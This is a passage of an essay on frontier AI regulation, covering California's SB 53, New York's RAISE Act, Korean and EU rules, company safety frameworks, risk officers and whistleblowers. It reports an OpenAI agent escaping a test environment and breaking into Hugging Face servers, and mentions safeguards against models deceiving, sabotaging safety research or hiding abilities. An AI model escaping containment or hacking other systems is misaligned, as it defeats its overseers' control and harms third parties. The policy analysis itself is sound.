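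When the company releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, how much outsiders took part, and the other steps it took under the framework. It can include these in a system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a model. It may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

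Risks from internal use are treated separately because a company may run its most capable model for months before selling it. The company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. Their value depends on how often the company's framework commits it to assessing these risks.

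The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The text appears to allow a company to change a rule, release a model under the new rule and explain the change afterwards. It also sets no standard for the justification and doesn't require an official to approve it.

A company that breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a misleading statement faces a civil penalty in California of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. For a company with worldwide revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. Bad publicity or a court's finding that they misled the public would probably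 deter the largest developers more than California's penalty would.

### New York and South Korea

New York's RAISE Act originally applied to models that had both used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The final version takes its thresholds and most of its framework requirements from California law.

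*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, identifies the remaining differences. Large developers must file a statement every two years naming their owners, and the deadline for reporting incidents is shorter. Fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million. The most important difference is that the law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, including new reporting and publication requirements. This fits the argument for disclosure better than California's arrangement. If the law's requirements are modest because the science is young, someone should have the power to add to them as the science matures. California's Department of Technology will recommend updates each year, but only to the definitions of who is covered, and the legislature would have to adopt them.

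South Korea's AI Basic Act relies less on publicity. Article 32 requires companies responsible for the largest AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. They must also set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Neither American law explicitly mentions a risk management system. The Korean sanctions are much weaker, however. The ministry can investigate and order a correction, and a company that ignores the order risks a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

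| | California | New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | At least 10^26 operations, plus further criteria |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | None in Article 32 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 22 January 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and comply with it | Publish a framework and comply with it | Manage risks and submit the results to the ministry |
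| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new office that writes rules | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 30 million won |

A US federal law could override the state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the Trump administration is promoting comprehensive federal legislation in place of a patchwork of state laws.

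### How much the frameworks promise

A law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks is only as demanding as those frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, who gave the low scores for risk tolerance mentioned earlier, assessed the full frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, which they derived from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues. Scores on each criterion could range from 0%, if the company's framework did not mention the matter, to 100%, if it could hardly be better. One researcher scored most of the criteria and another the rest, and two more checked the results for consistency.

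Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon scored 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found among the twelve for each criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median | Highest score | Best practices combined |
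|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Overall, including governance | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The combined score weakens the claim that industry practice is too new for the law to prescribe. A company could score three times the median just by copying promises its competitors have already made, so a legislature could require at least some of those promises without going beyond what the industry has accepted. The claim is stronger for risk analysis and evaluation, where even the best practices combined score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods for this may not exist yet.

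No company stated its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI came closer than most by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it did not state an acceptable probability for such harm. The companies also set no meaningful numerical targets for their safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

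The frameworks were even weaker on unknown risks. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% for processes to find kinds of risk not already on their lists, and the other three scored at most 10%. Immaturity does not fully explain this either, because OpenAI promised a dedicated workstream for new categories of risk in an early version of its framework and later dropped it. Measures against loss of control had a median score of only 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

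Several companies also tied their standards to what others do. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without them, although it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Meta's strictest threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. One developer's restraint does achieve less if another sells the same ability, but if every company measures itself against the least careful one, all of them can relax their standards without breaking their own commitments.

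These scores need some caution. The criteria come from SaferAI, which also argues for numerical risk limits, so a framework that takes a different approach loses marks for that. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, partly because it also covers safety research and the documents published with models. The exact ranking matters less than the gaps that all twelve companies share.

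The more basic limit is that Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careless company that writes well may score higher than a careful one that writes little. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. The researchers also checked only whether a process was present, not how good it was, so a company could earn marks for a capability threshold set far too high.

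The scores are also becoming outdated. They cover Anthropic's policy of May 2025, but not the separate compliance framework Anthropic published that December or the framework OpenAI published for SB 53 in May 2026. The documents that now have legal weight in California may be better or worse than the ones in the table.

### Rewriting the promise

A company that expects to break its framework can change the framework first. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions from two companies and found that both had become weaker in places. In its February 2025 draft, xAI wrote that outside experts would test its safeguards. In August it wrote only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. The draft also contained specific capability thresholds, which the August version omitted. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded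 the thresholds in the draft.

Google DeepMind's changes were subtler. One of its thresholds concerned models that speed up AI research. The older version of its framework gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, while the newer one refers only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates". The newer version also replaces three named internal councils involved in governance with an "appropriate governance function". This makes governance much harder for outsiders to check, because they can no longer look into whether a particular council met.

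Both companies made these changes before SB 53 took effect, and neither gave a clear justification. The law now requires one, but Anthropic's revision of February 2026 shows that a duty to justify changes makes them easier to scrutinize without preventing a company from dropping its commitments. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic removed its commitments to pause regardless of what its competitors did. It published extensive reasons, which Stelling and colleagues cite as proof that companies can change their frameworks openly. Those reasons gave critics something specific to argue with, which they did not have in the other two cases.

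It is also doubtful that SB 53 applied to this change, because Anthropic had already published a separate framework for complying with the Californian law, and the promise to pause was in its older, voluntary policy. A company can limit the framework that the state enforces to safer promises and keep its boldest ones in a voluntary policy. To prevent this, legislators would have to specify which promises belong in the legal framework, and so prescribe content after all.

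OpenAI also has two documents, but its revision went in the other direction. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 commits the company to assessing each new model for the four risks that the Code specifies. OpenAI must assign the model to one of three tiers for each risk, and each tier has different safeguards. OpenAI still uses its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

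A modest fix, which SB 53 does not include, would be to hold each model to the framework in force when its main training run began, unless the company had since made the framework stricter. Companies could still revise their frameworks as they learned more, but they could not relax a threshold because a finished model had crossed it.

### Accusations against OpenAI

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework required special safeguards for models with that rating, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog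 group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. Based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, OpenAI believed that the model had not shown such autonomy, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

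The Midas Project answered that a less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that a company should clarify its rules before a release. The second point is stronger, because a framework does little to constrain the decision to release a model if the company can settle the framework's meaning in the same document that announces the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous at all.

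SB 53 protects OpenAI less than its reply might suggest. The law has an exception for misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but none for failing to comply with a framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework meant. The law gives no guidance on whether to prefer the company's reading or the plain one, and no court has yet had to choose. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation at the time, and does not appear to have announced a finding or penalty over this model since.

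The Midas Project's next complaint, in September, depends less on interpretation. Forlini reports that OpenAI had not published risk tiers for any of the three major releases since its new framework: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The system cards had no sections on the new framework's four categories. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its older Preparedness Framework and gave Astra its highest cyber rating, but the Midas Project objects that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

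OpenAI said it was confident it was in compliance, and that the newer framework explains how its existing practices align with specific regulations. It may have assigned the tiers privately, which would satisfy a promise to assign them, but SB 53 also requires a company to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework, along with the results. Three releases with four categories each make 12 missing tiers. The maximum penalty would be $12 million if each missing tier counted as a violation, or $3 million if each release counted as one. Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

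This second complaint is easier to check because OpenAI had written something specific. A developer that promises three tiers for each of four risks can be caught if it leaves one out, but it is almost impossible to show that a developer broke a promise to "consider risks as appropriate". This gives companies an unfortunate incentive to write vaguer frameworks, unless the law sets a minimum level of detail.

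California took its strongest action against OpenAI so far after one of the company's AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued, accusing the company of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive promises about safety (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards it had produced since the incident.

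Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. Both remedies go well beyond the civil penalty in SB 53. The law's definition of a critical safety incident might not cover an escape like this one. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A company could therefore lose control of a model, see it break into another firm's servers, and still argue that it had no incident to report.

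## Who must answer for the risks: compliance functions and officers

These laws impose duties on companies, but people inside the companies have to carry them out. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its critics thought necessary, someone at OpenAI must have decided that the framework allowed it. A framework's value depends partly on whether the person making such a decision also runs the team that built the model, and on whether anyone can overrule them.

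The jobs of compliance officer and risk officer are easy to confuse. The compliance officer checks whether the company follows the law and its own rules, while the risk officer judges how dangerous a model is and whether the safeguards are good enough. A developer needs both judgements, even if one person makes them, because a model can be dangerous despite passing every test in the company's framework, and a company can break its framework over a harmless model.

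### The one post that the AI Act names

The AI Act does not require a company that only makes models to have a chief risk officer or a compliance officer. The only post it names for such companies is the authorised representative, which Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint. These providers include most frontier developers, which are American or Chinese.

Under Article 54, which Osborne Clarke reproduces as amended in 2026, the representative must

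- check that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and fulfilled its duties under Articles 53 and 55;
- keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release;
- give the AI Office the information it needs to judge compliance, if the office makes a reasoned request;
- cooperate with the AI Office in any action over the model, including when other companies have built the model into their products.

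The AI Office may deal with the representative instead of the provider. Providers of free and open-source models do not need a representative unless their models carry systemic risk.

The representative's duty to check compliance is demanding. To know whether a provider has fulfilled Article 55, the representative would have to judge whether the provider's tests were state of the art and its servers were secure. The provider must enable the representative to do this work, but Article 54 gives the representative no say in model releases.

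The representative's strongest power comes from its duty to resign and alert the AI Office if it suspects a breach. The provider then needs a new representative before it can release another model in the EU. This duty could give the AI Office a useful warning, but a representative who acts on it loses a client. The Act does not require the representative to be independent, so a company could apparently appoint its own European subsidiary.

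Providers of high-risk systems have a broader duty. Article 17(1)(m) requires an accountability framework that sets out what managers and other staff are responsible for in each part of the quality management system. It does not specify any posts either. A maker of hiring software could comply by recording who is responsible for test plans, data, incident reports and the other elements, and in a small firm the same person might be responsible for several.

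Banks and other financial institutions can meet most of Article 17, including this part, by following the governance rules in financial law. They must still have the risk management system, post-release monitoring and incident reporting that the Act requires. Legislators evidently thought banks already allocated responsibility well enough, but did not expect them to manage the risks of AI adequately without further rules.

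### Four roles in the Code

The Code goes much further. Commitment 8, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to clearly define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. The Code divides the work into four roles.

| Role | What the holder does | Who should hold it in a large company |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervises the whole risk process | A committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or an independent council |
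| Ownership | Manages the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development, with managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Helps the owners, conducts risk assessments and monitors the process | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development |
| Assurance | Tells the board whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit, for example, with audit staff and outside help as appropriate |

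The head of research should be responsible for the dangers of research because that person decides what to train, when, and with how many staff. If a separate safety team were responsible for the risks, researchers could treat them as someone else's problem. The arrangement also settles in advance who acts in an emergency. This matters because a signatory has only two days to send its first report if a model contributes to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

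The executive who monitors the risks must not also be responsible for the activities that produce them. A head of product who has promised customers a June release is badly placed to judge whether May's test results justify it.

The assignments in the table, including this separation, are a safe harbour. If a signatory follows all of them, as appropriate for its risks, the Code presumes that it has defined responsibilities properly. A signatory whose head of research also monitors risk has not automatically broken the Code, but it loses the presumption and may have to persuade the AI Office that its arrangement works. The Code does not give the monitoring executive a veto over releases.

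Smaller companies get some relief, as do what the EU calls small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees. One board member can take on oversight instead of a committee. An executive must still support and monitor the risk process, but the Code does not repeat the ban on that executive running research or products. In place of an audit function, the board can assess the process periodically, for example by approving the company's review of its framework. This relief is reasonable for a firm that cannot afford four separate departments, but the danger of a model does not depend on how many people the firm employs. A laboratory with 200 employees and enough rented chips could build a model with systemic risk and let its head of research monitor the risk process.

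The board must also check whether the people in these roles have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is perhaps the most important of these, because thorough tests of a large model use the same chips that researchers want for the next one. A risk officer without her own allocation has to ask the head of research for time on those chips. The Code sets no minimum and requires only that resources be appropriate to the risk.

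Finally, the company must promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code's example indicators include leaders who explain the framework to staff, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys showing that employees are comfortable raising concerns. A survey is better evidence than a speech by the chief executive, because its results can reflect badly on the company. A signatory does not have to show every indicator.

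### The three lines model and internal audit

The Code's roles closely resemble the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model, which is common in banking and other industries. The managers who make and sell the product form the first line and own its risks. Risk and compliance specialists form the second line, which advises and monitors those managers and challenges their decisions. Internal auditors form the third line. They examine everyone else's work and report to the board, which oversees all three lines.

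The difference between monitoring and auditing matters most when the monitoring fails. A chief risk officer who designed the test programme is unlikely to notice a gap in it. Internal auditors are better placed to find and report the gap because they did not design the programme and do not depend on the chief risk officer for promotion.

Jonas Schuett's 2023 article *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* makes three main arguments for such a function. Auditors could find risk practices that do not work and give the board a more accurate picture of the risks than it gets from executives who want to release a product. They could also be a contact point for whistleblowers, since they are independent of senior management.

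Schuett concedes that internal audit might not be enough. In practice, few auditors can tell whether researchers drew out a model's full hacking abilities, and the people with that skill are mostly employed building or testing models. An auditor without it can still check the records of a test, as a certification auditor would. Schuett calls internal audit an obvious first step, which seems right because it requires no new science.

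### Who does what in one release

The invented company that released its model on 1 June 2027 might have divided the work as follows.

| Date in 2027 | Office-holder | Task |
|---|---|---|
| By 15 March | Compliance officer | Notifies the Commission that training has crossed the threshold |
| By 12 April | Board's risk committee | Approves the safety framework on the chief risk officer's advice |
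| April | Chief risk officer | Signs the evaluation plan, which lists the tests, the testers, the computing time and the scores that trigger stronger safeguards |
| May | Test team, under the chief risk officer | Runs the tests and finds that the model completes 40% of the simulated break-ins, above the 35% trigger |
| Late May | Head of research | Adds the safeguards that the framework requires at this level; the test team then tries to defeat them |
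| 31 May | Chief executive and head of research | Sign the decision to release, with the chief risk officer's written opinion attached |
| 1 June | Compliance officer | Gives the AI Office the Model Report |
| June | Chief risk officer | Reports to the board's risk committee on the decision and the remaining risk |
| July | Head of internal audit | Examines records from the release and reports the missing April test directly to the committee |

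The last row shows why the company needs an auditor as well as a risk officer. The chief risk officer was supposed to monitor the programme that included the hacking test an engineer forgot in April, so she might have been slow to report the gap or described it as minor.

The Code requires signatories to keep track of their key decisions on systemic risk so that they can show the AI Office how they followed the Code, but it does not require the signatures or the written opinion. Adding names and objections to that record would take little extra work, and a chief executive who overruled a written objection would have to expect a regulator or a court to read it after an accident.

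The compliance officer would also have been the right person to clarify an ambiguous framework like OpenAI's, which can be read as applying a safeguard to every model with a high cyber rating or only to those that are also highly autonomous. She can ask which reading is correct in April, before anyone knows the results, whereas by the end of May the company knows which answer would delay the release.

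### What the large developers have

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' published frameworks, and the lowest governance scores were for several ordinary features of corporate risk management.

| Feature | Companies scoring 0% | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 8 of 12 | 75% (Anthropic) |
| Risk committee of managers | 9 of 12 | 90% (G42) |
| Central risk function | 9 of 12 | 50% (NVIDIA) |
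| Internal audit | 7 of 12 | 50% (Microsoft) |
| Oversight body outside the board | 10 of 12 | 75% (Anthropic) |

The median was therefore 0% for each of these five features. The median for governance overall was 20%, with Anthropic scoring 49%, G42 38%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25% and Google DeepMind 12%. The companies did much better on procedures for deciding whether to proceed with a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. Most had written down how they would make this decision but had not specified who would check it.

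A company that combined the best governance practices of all twelve companies would score 75% on governance, far higher than the equivalent score for any other part of risk management. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the governance score is higher because banks, nuclear operators and airlines developed these practices long ago. Immature science does not excuse a developer for having no head of internal audit, though it may excuse one for being unable to estimate the probability of a biological attack.

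The scores rate only companies' documents. A large listed company such as Amazon presumably has internal auditors whether or not its AI framework mentions them, though those auditors may never have looked at a model evaluation. The next table compares what four companies have published with the roles set out in the Code.

| Role | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
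| Oversight | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board's Safety and Security Committee | No clear board role | No clear board role |
| Ownership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership | Unclear | Designated senior executives |
| Support and monitoring | Partly the Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group | Internal councils, which the newer framework does not name | Chief Responsible AI Officer, with unclear duties |
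| Assurance | Internal reviews and a yearly outside review of procedure | No internal audit in the framework; some outside tests | Governance reviews by an unnamed body | Internal audit, with unclear scope |

**Anthropic** has had a Responsible Scaling Officer since the first version of its policy in 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer made decisions or only advised on them. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the officer shares in decisions. Staff experts draft a regular Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for development and release. The officer also reviews major contracts, interprets the policy, oversees its resources and receives reports of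 possible breaches.

This concentrates responsibility in one officer. In the Code's terms, the officer owns the risks, monitors them, and is also a compliance officer. Anthropic provides some protection by letting staff report a breach to someone else, including an executive who does not report to the officer. The board receives an update on such reports every quarter.

The overlap is greater because senior executives have held the post. In 2024 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-founder, took it over from Sam McCandlish, a fellow co-founder who was chief technology officer, according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools. The July 2026 policy describes the holder only as a designated member of staff. If Kaplan still holds the post and is responsible for research, Anthropic could not rely on him as its monitoring executive under the Code's safe harbour. It could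 assign that role to someone else in the separate framework it uses for legal compliance.

Oversight at Anthropic comes partly from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The board and the Trust normally see a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. But if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors create similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves. This extra check is sensible because a company under commercial pressure will find that argument attractive. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

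**OpenAI** separates the roles more cleanly. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee can reverse their decision. Stelling and colleagues gave both the advisory group and the board committee 90%. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor with no management post at OpenAI, became the committee's chair in 2024. The leaders can also decide without the advisory group, which is a weakness. The committee could still reverse such a decision, but it would first have to learn of it, and after a release it may be too late.

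**Google DeepMind** is harder to assess. Its newer framework no longer names the three internal councils that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), could review and approve the company's response when a model reached a dangerous level of ability. In 2025 Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, led the council most concerned with advanced AI. He is well qualified to understand the risks, but a chief scientist is not the independent executive the Code describes.

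Microsoft scored 75% for naming senior executives who own the risks, the highest of the twelve. Natasha Crampton, its Chief Responsible AI Officer in 2025, is a lawyer who did not run research, so she would have been a natural candidate for the monitoring role. But Microsoft's framework does not define her duties clearly enough to tell whether she held it.

### Can an officer on the payroll stop a release?

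Sceptics doubt that compliance functions and officers matter much when billions of dollars depend on a release. The company hires the risk officer, sets her pay and can dismiss her. Developers also often pay senior staff partly in shares. If an officer holds $20 million in shares and a successful release would raise their value by 5%, she stands to gain $1 million by approving it. Even if she is honest, this may make the case for release seem a little more convincing to her.

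Supporters of risk officers reply that officers can be effective without dramatic refusals. An officer with access to the board can slow a bad decision, make it more visible, and influence plans months before a release date is set. Outsiders would see few of these successes, because a dangerous model that a company redesigns early never causes a public dispute.

Banking offers the best evidence, because banks had risk officers before the 2008 financial crisis and the crisis tested them all at once. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, by Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013), compares large American banks using an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk function was. The index reflected whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among the five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active the board's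 risk committee was.

Banks that scored higher on the index before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, better returns and smaller losses on the worst trading days. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower extreme risk in the next. The index measures influence more than job titles, which fits the sceptics' point that an officer without standing achieves little. A 2012 study by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks performed better in the same crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive.

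However, Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found in 2017 that American banks expanded their use of new and risky derivatives after appointing chief risk officers. They suggest that many of these officers saw their job as maximising returns for a given level of risk, and that traders policed themselves less once someone else was responsible for risk. AI researchers might react in the same way to a new safety executive. This is a good argument for the Code's decision to leave ownership of the risks with the heads of research and product.

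None of these studies shows that appointing a strong officer makes a company safer, because cautious banks may be more likely to give a risk officer money and status. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical methods to reduce this problem but could not assign risk officers to banks at random.

The comparison with AI also has limits. A bank's risk officer works with long records of defaults and prices, while a risk officer at an AI developer may have to judge an ability that has only recently appeared. Bank supervisors can inspect a bank's books and require it to hold more capital. The studies measured losses to banks and their shareholders. Shareholders have good reason to want an officer who prevents those losses, but much of the harm from a misused model would fall on people who own no shares in the company.

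The evidence supports giving a risk officer seniority and direct access to the board, but it gives little reason to rely on that officer alone. An officer who can raise objections with the board, and whom the chief executive cannot quietly dismiss, has a fair chance of delaying a bad release. Without those protections, the role may improve the company's reputation more than it improves safety.

### The compliance function that ChatGPT needs

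EU law already contains such protections, but they are in the Digital Services Act, which regulates online services. Article 41 of that Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to have a compliance function that is independent of their operations. This function must have enough authority, staff and access to the company's top management body. Its head must be a senior manager with separate responsibility for compliance, who reports directly to that body and can warn it about risks. The company cannot remove the head without the body's approval.

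The compliance officers check that the company has identified and reported the risks the Act covers and taken reasonable measures against them. They also organise the yearly independent audit, advise managers and employees, and cooperate with regulators. The management body must itself approve the company's approach to these risks and review it at least once a year.

These duties now extend to an AI chatbot. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, along with the platforms Reddit and Roblox (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). The threshold for designation is an average of 45 million users a month in the EU. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in this category (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). The companies have four months from notification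 to comply, which puts the deadline in January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*).

OpenAI will therefore need an independent head of compliance for ChatGPT, but not for the models behind it. The Digital Services Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but for risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections or minors. The head of compliance would have to deal with a chatbot that spreads false voting information, but would have no clear authority under Article 41 over a new model that can break into hospital networks, particularly if OpenAI sold it only to programmers through a separate service.

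The law protects the compliance officer for a chat interface better than the risk officer for the model behind it, which is difficult to defend. The simplest remedy would be to copy Article 41's rules on reporting and dismissal into the next version of the Code. The risk officer would still have no veto, because under Article 41 the officer can warn the management body, but that body decides.

### Employees who report problems

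If the officers fail or are responsible for the wrongdoing, other employees may be the only people who know about it. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally respond to its substance within three months. Workers can also report directly to the authorities. The directive forbids retaliation against workers who had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true.

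The directive covers breaches of law, which leaves a gap where the law is vague. A tester might think a model is too dangerous to release even though the company has followed every step in its framework. One of the Code's signs of a healthy risk culture is that the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks. This covers the tester even if nobody has broken a rule, but it is only an example, so it protects the tester much less than a statute would.

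When the Code appeared, its chairs and vice-chairs found the existing whistleblower protections too limited and asked the AI Office to open its own channel for AI whistleblowers. They wanted it to allow anonymous communication and meet the same response times as national authorities. The Commission launched a reporting tool in November 2025. An engineer in San Francisco can use it, but if her employer dismissed her for reporting, she would probably have to rely on American law.

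California's SB 53 gives whistleblowers some legal protection. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it described the protections as covering reports of both violations of the law and "specific and substantial dangers" to public health or safety from catastrophic risk. An employee can therefore report a serious danger even if the company has broken no rule. Companies may not use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, update the employee monthly on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, except that an executive accused in a report does not receive it.

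The main limit of these protections is that they cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other Californian law generally protects employees who report a breach of the law, but not necessarily those who report a danger that is lawful. If a salesperson learned from a customer that a new model had helped someone plan an attack, and her managers ignored her warning, SB 53 would not protect her, even though she might know more about the danger than anyone on the safety team.

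Some company policies are broader. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports from any of its staff about possible breaches of its policy, promises to protect those who make them, and rules out contracts that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. Stelling and colleagues also gave G42, Microsoft and xAI at least 75% for protecting employees who speak up, but gave OpenAI 25% because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy without promising that the company will not retaliate.

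## Whether the process keeps pace with the models

If an employee reports a danger that nobody had considered, the company's risk assessment is out of date. Such assessments become outdated quickly. OpenAI made three major releases between late May and September 2026, and a model can also change after release, for example when its developer connects it to new tools. Under all four views, risk management should therefore continue as long as a model is in use, but the views differ on what should prompt a company to reassess the risks.

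| View | What sets off a new assessment |
|---|---|
| Each model needs its own cycle | Stages of training, changes to the model or its use, incidents, and a six-month limit for the most capable models |
| ISO-style quality management | Dates that the company plans in advance, plus faults and incidents |
| Numerical limits | A test score that crosses a threshold, or a new danger that changes the risk model |
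| Companies' own frameworks | Whatever the framework promises; in California, also a yearly review and each new or substantially modified model |

Under ISO/IEC 42001, top management reviews the system on planned dates even if nothing seems wrong, whereas a company that waits for an event has to notice the event first. But a review held every March is little help with a model that the company releases in June and changes in August. Corrective action can happen between reviews, but only after the company misses a requirement, and a model can become more dangerous while the company meets all of them. The Code uses both events and dates to trigger reviews.

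### Trigger points and monitoring

During development, the company runs the quick tests at trigger points it chooses. Samwald and colleagues suggest defining these points by time, training computation, development stage, who has access, what tools the model can use, or how much computation it may use to answer a request. If a quick test gives a worrying result, the company must widen or deepen its assessment, if necessary by repeating the full process required before release.

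OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the framework it wrote for the Code, is looser. It says OpenAI "may from time to time" run quick tests and gives two example triggers: the release of an updated model, and a reason to believe a model's risks have materially changed. Neither is a fixed point in training. The second is also a poor trigger, because quick tests are meant to give the company such a reason. The full framework, which the AI Office can read, may be more precise.

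After release, the company must monitor how the model behaves and how people use it. The Code's suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, analysis of usage records, and searches of forums and known malware for signs of misuse. These searches matter most for models that anyone can download, since the developer has no usage records for copies on other people's computers.

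Unless a model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, the company must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning where available. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

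Monitoring is hard because dangerous behaviour is rare. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, published by the think tank Centre for European Policy (cep), Küsters warns that finding signs of trouble in one case afterwards is different from raising an alarm in time. Suppose one session in a million is dangerous, and a monitor catches every dangerous session but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In 10 million sessions, staff would receive ten real alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

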